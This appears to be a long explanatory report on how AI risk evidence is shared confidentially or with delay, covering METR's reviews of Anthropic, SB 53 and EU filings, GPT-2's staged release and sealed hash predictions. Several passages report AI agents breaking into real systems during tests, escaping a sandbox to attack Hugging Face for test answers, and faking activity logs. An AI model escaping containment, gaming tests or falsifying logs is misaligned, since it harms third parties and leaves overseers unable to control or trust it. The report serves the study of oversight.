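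After reading the questionnaire, METR found faults that were not apparent from the published summary. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the headline result would have been the same if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. The questionnaire began by telling staff that their answers would help decide whether to rule a danger threshold in or out, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

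The reported survey result was also wrong. Of the 16 respondents, three had at first said a replacement was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that on reflection none of them believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly given the new answer, because Anthropic judged that this person had been answering a different question. An accurate summary would have reported 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

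METR had read about the same survey two months earlier. In its March review, it criticised the follow-up but repeated that all five had changed their answers. It found the missing one only when it had more detail about what happened. The mistake was small and correcting it did not change the conclusion, but it was in the company's main piece of evidence, and a closer reading of the public documents would not have revealed it.

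METR removed its objection to the count from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the number. It removed another objection because it expected Anthropic to say that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. METR kept its objections to the survey's design. It also kept a more fundamental objection, that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the direction.

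METR accepted that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to show it. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Readers told only that an outside reviewer agreed could wrongly assume that the safety argument METR was asked to review had persuaded it.

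### More access and less to publish

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR had pressed this point in both sabotage reviews.

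The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of these reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one and thought it should at least do so next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

METR reviewed two sections of the report in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the text. Anthropic did not redact the review. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change METR's conclusions.

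The other review, on automated research, used much more material, including a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data that Anthropic shared. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

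METR published its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on the same day, 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

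In the spring, someone who distrusted METR could still follow most of its reasoning, because the hidden passages had made little difference. By November, they could no longer do so for the most important evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders could not check. The deeper access probably made METR's judgement better informed but harder for the public to assess.

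### OpenAI's list of rejected advice

OpenAI had tried a narrower confidential review in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Such a release cannot be withdrawn, so the company first trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these fell short of the "High" level in its safety policy. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed the method. They saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the paper's authors.

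OpenAI reported in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked most urgent. It trained the model further on data about fixing faulty laboratory procedures and added a new test of that skill, with questions that could not have leaked into the training data. It declined to drop an older test of the same skill because, after checking the questions, it still considered the test informative. It also declined to stop comparing open and closed models when judging cybersecurity risk, because it found the comparison useful context.

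When a company gives its reasons for rejecting advice, outsiders can judge whether an answer like "we checked the questions" is a good one. METR's paired reviews show which objections Anthropic left unresolved, but usually not why. However, METR kept the list of objections itself, whereas OpenAI counted and summarised the advice it received on gpt-oss. A company that summarises its critics' advice has some room to make what it rejected sound minor.

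### What METR's agreement is worth

In these reviews, Anthropic chose the threats, wrote the argument and selected most of the evidence, and METR looked for weaknesses. After the pilot, METR distinguished this kind of review from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case for how dangerous a system is. It attempted that broader assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with four companies taking part. A reviewer who starts from the developer's document can easily miss a danger that the document doesn't mention. METR sometimes did notice such omissions. For example, it pointed out that AI might speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's argument had left out.

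METR also had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. After the pilot, it said its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. One sympathetic commentator thought such reviews could give a reasonably accurate picture if companies did not brazenly lie, but worried about companies choosing biased reviewers and about what would happen once the risks and the pressure on everyone involved were greater.

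Anthropic also held a veto over the publication of several of these reviews, which makes their favourable verdicts less informative. For the two reviews of early 2026, METR was allowed to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made it hard for Anthropic to veto a review secretly, although outsiders would still not have learned the contents of a vetoed review. METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic's one intervention in the Opus 4.6 review led METR to reword a minor point about how the model's training had changed, and METR disclosed this.

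The most direct criticism came from Gyges (2026), who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

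A month later, Anthropic set out its own conditions for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the reports of a METR team with standing access to the company, but kept the right to make narrow redactions. Giving up the veto addresses part of the complaint about authority, but Anthropic still grants the access, and the financial conditions do not cover friendships.

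METR's published criticism is some evidence that those friendships have not silenced it. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate or suggest that its models had crossed a warning threshold. But these cases can't show how often METR would accept an unsound argument. In the pilot, the Opus 4.6 review and both reviews of automated research, METR accepted the company's overall estimate of a low risk, and it has not yet had to tell Anthropic in public that a model is too dangerous. If the risk really was low each time, a lenient reviewer would have reached the same conclusion as a strict one.

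The reviews also arrived late. By the time the pilot review appeared, Anthropic had two newer models that the report did not cover. The May 2026 review of automated research excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. Criticism this late can improve the next report, and it changed how Anthropic trained some later models, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model under review.

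Preparing for a reviewer can expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic nor METR had known of it in March, when METR counted the absence of major incidents since the model's release in the model's favour. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened during testing, before the release. But in its pilot review METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into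 finding and recording incidents, because a claim to have found none is reliable only if the search was thorough.

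## Confidential safety filings to regulators in California and the European Union

METR read Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it to. A government can instead require a developer to give officials safety arguments that the public does not see. California does this by statute. The European Union does it through a voluntary code, which companies can follow to meet duties they already have under EU law.

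### California's public documents and private summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

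A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. A committee analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so a developer could comply by explaining whether and how it manages the risks.

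The developer may redact these published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore check a redaction long after publication, but the statute doesn't assign anyone to check redactions routinely. METR checked the redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and found one that was mislabelled.

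AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code or run experiments, and a model could cause harm during that use by getting around the company's oversight. SB 53 requires a large developer to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The law doesn't require the developer to attach the assessment itself or the evidence behind it.

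Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the Public Records Act, under which people can request state documents. SB 53 lets officials pass reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but that provision does not include the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must also produce an annual report from January 2027 containing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but that requirement does not include the summaries either. Legislators therefore have no stated way to obtain them.

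Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to send a required summary and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law therefore deters lying but does much less about honest mistakes. A company that misinformed Cal OES through an internal misunderstanding, as Anthropic once misinformed METR, might well not have broken any law, and the mistake would go uncorrected unless an official asked the right question.

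### The report to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. The code's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

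Companies that sign the chapter must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explained. In the report, the company must explain how it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what conditions that justification would fail. The company also includes a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test of the model, so that officials can judge whether the company interpreted the results correctly.

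The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most. Companies publish one only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report to see whether a removal conceals a weakness in the argument. Cal OES can't do this for the documents published in California, because developers keep the unredacted versions.

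The code also requires qualified, independent outsiders, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The company's filing must include any available reports by the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, or explain why it used none. An official without the skill to test a model can at least compare the company's account with an outsider's.

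The EU's filing duty has a large gap that California's does not. It begins when a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover a stronger model that the company keeps for its own research.

### The position in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, but by its own terms it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Moses (2026) reported in a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that a US Justice Department litigation task force was targeting California's AI laws. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can start enforcing them in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for models already on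 the market.

The public doesn't know which developers have sent California their internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for filing them but doesn't list who has used it. Speaking about compliance in general, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. No official in California or Brussels appears to have publicly challenged the contents of a particular confidential filing.

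The hearing concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the open internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

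SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. A deputy director of the agency told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agency's reading is open to some dispute, because OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, and Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Outsiders can question the reading because OpenAI disclosed the incident and the law is public.

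They can't do the same with the internal-use summaries. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, so on the default schedule it would probably have sent Cal OES a summary between then and the hearing. The public does not know whether it did, or whether any summary mentioned that agents might escape.

In February, by contrast, a watchdog called the Midas Project used a public document to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards on models that posed a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog said OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation, but the public framework let a small organisation with no special access compare what the company had promised with what it appeared to have done.

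### What officials can find

Officials have one advantage over METR in that they don't depend on a developer's goodwill. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models. A subpoena doesn't need the company's consent, so it can cover questions that the company might not let outside researchers examine. The AI Office can also demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

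Officials can also compare companies' summaries. Within days of OpenAI announcing its breakout, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If all three had described weak test environments in their summaries, an official at Cal OES could have recognised an industry-wide problem before any of them announced a breakout. But SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess its risks and how much detail to include, so the summaries may be hard to compare.

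A more basic difficulty is who will read the summaries. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) announced that Michael Chen had joined Cal OES in June as its AI science adviser. Chen had worked at METR, where he helped review a developer's sabotage risk report, and his duties at Cal OES include risks from internal use. He is very well suited to questioning these summaries, but he is one person with several other duties. If five developers each filed every quarter, they would produce 20 summaries a year. METR took two weeks to send Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report, and 20 reviews at that pace would take 40 weeks. A summary is quicker to read than a full report, but it also gives the reader less to check.

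As amended in July 2025, SB 53 would have added outside readers by requiring annual third-party audits starting in 2030, but the Legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. The auditors would have checked only whether a company was following its own safety rules, and a company can do that while relying on a bad argument.

California is considering having independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, asked for advice on this. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for state standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. They are not yet law. Leathley's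 *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that lawmakers at a hearing in late October promised a comprehensive package of AI bills for the next session. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so mandatory verification may not begin before 2028 unless the Legislature passes it as an urgent measure.

Employees may catch some problems that officials miss. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who knows a summary is false can therefore report it without waiting for Cal OES to notice. The protection covers disclosures to certain officials and to people with the relevant authority inside the company, but it doesn't list outside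 evaluators. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators, and said they had mishandled sensitive material.

### The argument over confidentiality

The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these filings might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident if made public. This is plausible for internal-use summaries, because a useful one might explain which of a company's monitoring systems an AI agent could evade. That would help an attacker, and it would also help a future model if it ended up in training data. A company may also admit more weaknesses when competitors and journalists won't read the admission. This effect is probably limited in California, because the attorney general can use a filing against the company that wrote it.

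These reasons justify withholding the details of a summary, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the fact that a company filed one. METR's readers knew which report it had examined, whether METR agreed with it, and what its main objections were. Cal OES gives the public no verdict, so people in California cannot tell whether officials examined a summary closely or never opened it. When Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, he warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. Secret filings could have the same effect on people who assume that an agency has checked the safety arguments it receives.

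Knowing that the filings exist gives outsiders a little reassurance, because a company that lies in one risks a penalty and exposure by its own staff. However, the maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the risk of a penalty does not show that an honest argument is sound. Cal OES could tell the public much more at little risk by publishing which companies filed and when, whether its staff asked for more evidence, and whether a company revised its assessment as a result. SB 53 does not require it to publish any of this.

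## The staged release of GPT-2 and later publication delays

SB 53 sets no date for publishing the summaries that developers file with California. A temporary delay is easier to judge, because once it ends anyone can compare the original warning with the withheld material. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, was an early test of this in AI. OpenAI said that releasing the full model was too risky, then released it in four steps over about nine months.

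GPT-2 is a language model that learned to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue any passage a user types in. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published its results in *Better language models and their implications* and released a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as misleading news articles, faked social media posts and phishing messages.

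OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it announced that it would release larger versions in stages, studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

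| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | none given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys by researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners that had early access.

### What the partners measured

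By August, four institutions were studying the unreleased full model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen text. OpenAI also published a standard legal agreement that other organisations could use to share unreleased models.

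In one group of readers in the Cornell research, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. The 72% figure overstates what the model could do alone, because a person periodically chose which of its samples to show. The study is still a fair test of the danger OpenAI had described, since a propagandist would also throw away bad drafts.

OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the full model's small gain in credibility over the August model made it more inclined to publish the full model. The gain in the table is 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 points between the May and August models. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes surveys about the same three versions, run on three different dates, with 125 people per treatment in the first round. If OpenAI's scores came from surveys of that size, a gap of 0.19 could easily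 be due to chance.

Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce synthetic propaganda for them. The work did not establish that anyone was attempting such misuse.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI said this was too inaccurate to use alone. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 machine-written articles but also flag 495 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. At 99.9%, about 91% of the flagged articles would be machine-written.

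### Two students replicate the model

In February, outsiders had little basis for judging how dangerous GPT-2 was. OpenAI had hand-picked the published samples, which it admitted was a form of cherry-picking. It estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, but nobody else could check this by testing the full model. In May it released about 250,000 samples for each model size and setting, including the two sizes it was still withholding. Outsiders could now see how often the text became incoherent, but they could not find out what the full model would write after fine-tuning without access to the model itself.

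OpenAI's example persuaded at least some people who could have released a similar model to wait. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The start-up Hugging Face chose not to release the large version, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model that wrote news articles. Another person, who had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, decided against releasing it after discussing the question with others, and published the reasons.

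That restraint ended later in August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had been master's students at Brown University, released their own full-size version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

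The students' model predicted unseen text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they reported, which gave outsiders independent reason to believe OpenAI's technical results. But the students could not tell whether they had filtered the web pages as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had never published its criteria. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors without success, so they had to guess, whereas Katz could question Wiles about any line of his proof. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the students' substitute for the withheld data nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023.

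### Whether the delay was worth it

Commentators had disagreed from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the research group fast.ai published the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to generate than ever before and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

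In August, Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's later results partly support this. It found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, and that training detectors on this text made them more accurate. However, researchers could already train detectors on the samples OpenAI had published in May. The delay mainly slowed work on fine-tuned versions, which were harder to detect and which a serious propagandist would be likely to use.

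Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had welcomed MIRI's secrecy because it would produce data, and he defended the staged release for a similar reason. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay had not been particularly useful because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

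The delay let people replace guesses with measurements. In February OpenAI had only speculated that readers would believe GPT-2's articles, and by the autumn it had survey results. It is harder to show that the measurements changed any decision. In August OpenAI said the findings on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but in the same post it released a model twice the size of the previous one. By November other developers had published larger models than GPT-2, so the last weeks of the delay had little to do with restricting access to the technology. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

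In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. For most of the period only the smaller versions were public, so the lack of cases could mean that the delay had worked or that the danger had been slight. The students' model is better evidence, because it was available for more than two months before the full release and OpenAI still found no strong sign of harm. But successful misuse would have been hard to spot, because the output would have looked like ordinary writing. As far as anyone could observe in 2019, GPT-2 itself did not cause the harm OpenAI had feared. A year of watching GPT-2 could not settle OpenAI's broader worry about what more reliable and coherent text generators would make possible.

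Staged release also relies on using small models to predict what larger ones will do. That was reasonable for GPT-2, whose output became gradually more credible as model size increased. It would be much less reliable for an ability that appears only in the largest model, such as competent help with a weapon, because every earlier stage would look safe.

### What makes a delay checkable

A fixed end date lets outsiders distinguish a delay from a refusal. In February 2019 OpenAI set a date for discussing its release strategy, and met it, but set no date for releasing the full model. In August it said it expected to release the model in "a few months". If it had then said nothing for a year, nobody could have shown that it had broken a promise.

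Some dangers don't end on a predictable date, so a developer may prefer to state the condition under which it will publish. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the newest version, or a finding by one of its partners, could change its plan, but it didn't say how serious either would have to be. It called the final rise in credibility small only after seeing the figure. If it had announced in advance that it would accept a rise of up to half a point at each step, outsiders could have applied the rule themselves. The full model would have passed, but the August model would not.

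The early readers must also be free to disagree in public. OpenAI chose the partners, and a partner that hoped to study the next model had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers would not fear losing access over unflattering results. OpenAI published Middlebury's unwelcome finding, but outsiders could not know whether any partner had held back a criticism.

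OpenAI did best at publishing its reasons. It explained its decisions at every stage, and in November it admitted that it was continuing the staged release partly to provide an example of one. Readers can see from that admission that the safety case for the delay had weakened.

A developer must also be able to keep the material private until the delay ends. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

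### Norms and embargoes since 2019

The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that includes OpenAI, spent the next two years consulting researchers about publication. Its guidance distinguishes a timed release, with a date announced in advance, from an "evented" release, which follows a trigger such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. Authors can also announce a date on which they will reconsider.

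Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended that conferences and journals review a paper's risks separately from its scientific merit, using experts from several fields. These reviewers could suggest redactions, a staged release or access for vetted people if a paper was risky. The report warned reviewers not to rely only on the dangers authors listed, since that would give authors a reason to hide the worst ones. It also acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to tell whether research is being withheld for safety or to protect valuable intellectual property.

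Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relayed an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the policy as an attempt to stay ahead of competitors, with researchers needing several approvals before they could publish. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, DeepMind reportedly set a definite period, but outsiders can't check that the company keeps to it without knowing which papers are under embargo and when each embargo began.

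Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. If so, readers of the published papers would think better of those models than they should.

Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, but it published only a simplified six-page card, three weeks after the release. By contrast, outsiders could study OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2 in 2019 before most of them could use the full model.

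Delay has a clearer purpose in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, and the embargo can end when the maker has fixed it. The Partnership on AI pointed out that AI research often has no equivalent of the maker. Nobody can patch people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video, so it is unclear whom to warn or when the delay should end. Some of the latest delays at AI companies are closer to those in computer security. For example, Anthropic restricted the 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws, and embargoed AI-found results about lattice cryptography for two weeks.

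Authors could revise their paper during an embargo without readers knowing. The Partnership suggested that authors who delay a paper publish a hash of it at the start, mainly so that they could later claim credit for the discovery. Readers could also use the hash to check that the paper they receive is the one written before the delay.

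## Sealed predictions published as hashes

People also use hashes to seal predictions, so that they can prove after an event that they predicted it, without having told anyone beforehand. In 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, suggested this in the post *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?* for people who claimed to know how to build human-level AI but thought their ideas too dangerous to publish. The user hoped they could seal their ideas and get credit if they turned out to be right.

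### How a commitment works

Seventeenth-century scientists sealed discoveries as anagrams, and one of Galileo's unscrambled into a Latin sentence announcing that the most distant planet had a triple form, which was how he first saw Saturn's rings. The modern procedure has five steps:

1. The author writes the prediction as a text, M.
2. The author generates a long random string, R, and attaches it to M.
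3. The author runs the combined text through a public hash function such as SHA-512, which turns a text of any length into a string of 512 bits. The result is the hash, H.
4. The author publishes H somewhere that outsiders can check the date, and keeps M and R secret.
5. After the event the author publishes M and R. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with H.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out two properties that a good commitment needs. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that someone who sees only H learns nothing about M, and binding, meaning that the author cannot feasibly find a second text that fits the same H. In the paper's example, an insurance company whose AI model has passed an audit publishes a commitment to that model so that customers can check that the company has not switched to another one.

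Whoever seals a prediction has to reveal exactly the text they hashed. In 2010 a LessWrong user sealed a guess about the next chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial by Eliezer Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky might change the plot if he read the guess. After the user revealed it, a reader recomputed the hash and got a different one, because the reader's computer had added an invisible line break to the end of the text. Without the line break the hashes matched, and the reader became 99% confident that the user had written the guess on the stated date.

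The author must also keep M and R safe. An author who loses the random string can never open the prediction, and a hacker who steals both learns the secret. People who answered the 2022 question suggested writing them on paper or storing them in a password manager. An author whose prediction failed could pretend to have lost the string, so leaving a copy with someone else would be sensible.

A personal web page is a poor place to publish the hash, because its owner can edit it. A newspaper, Bitcoin's public ledger, or a page saved by the Internet Archive is safer. One person suggested mailing oneself a sealed letter and using the postmark as proof of the date. Others objected that nobody could tell whether the envelope had been opened, and that a cheat could mail ten different predictions and destroy the nine that turned out wrong.

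### The sealed prediction of January 2011

The best-known example on LessWrong is *a sealed prediction*, a short post from 28 January 2011 by Quirinus_Quirrell, an account named after a scheming professor in Yudkowsky's serial. The post gave a SHA-1 hash of the prediction and said that the subject would have to wait. The hash was meant to show later that the prediction had not been obvious only in hindsight, and to strengthen Quirrell's resolve to write an article about it. Several readers copied the hash into their own comments, where Quirrell could not edit it.

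One reader worried that SHA-1 would soon be broken and asked Quirrell to hash the same text with other functions. The reader also asked for a text that began with Quirrell's name and the words "predict that", so that Quirrell could not choose all of it freely. Quirrell supplied three more hashes.

Another reader pointed out that Quirrell could never mention the prediction again if it was false, a problem that better hashes could not fix. This reader proposed asking about it periodically and, after a few months of silence, assuming it was wrong. Someone else expected Quirrell to admit a mistake, since doing so would raise the account's standing on the forum.

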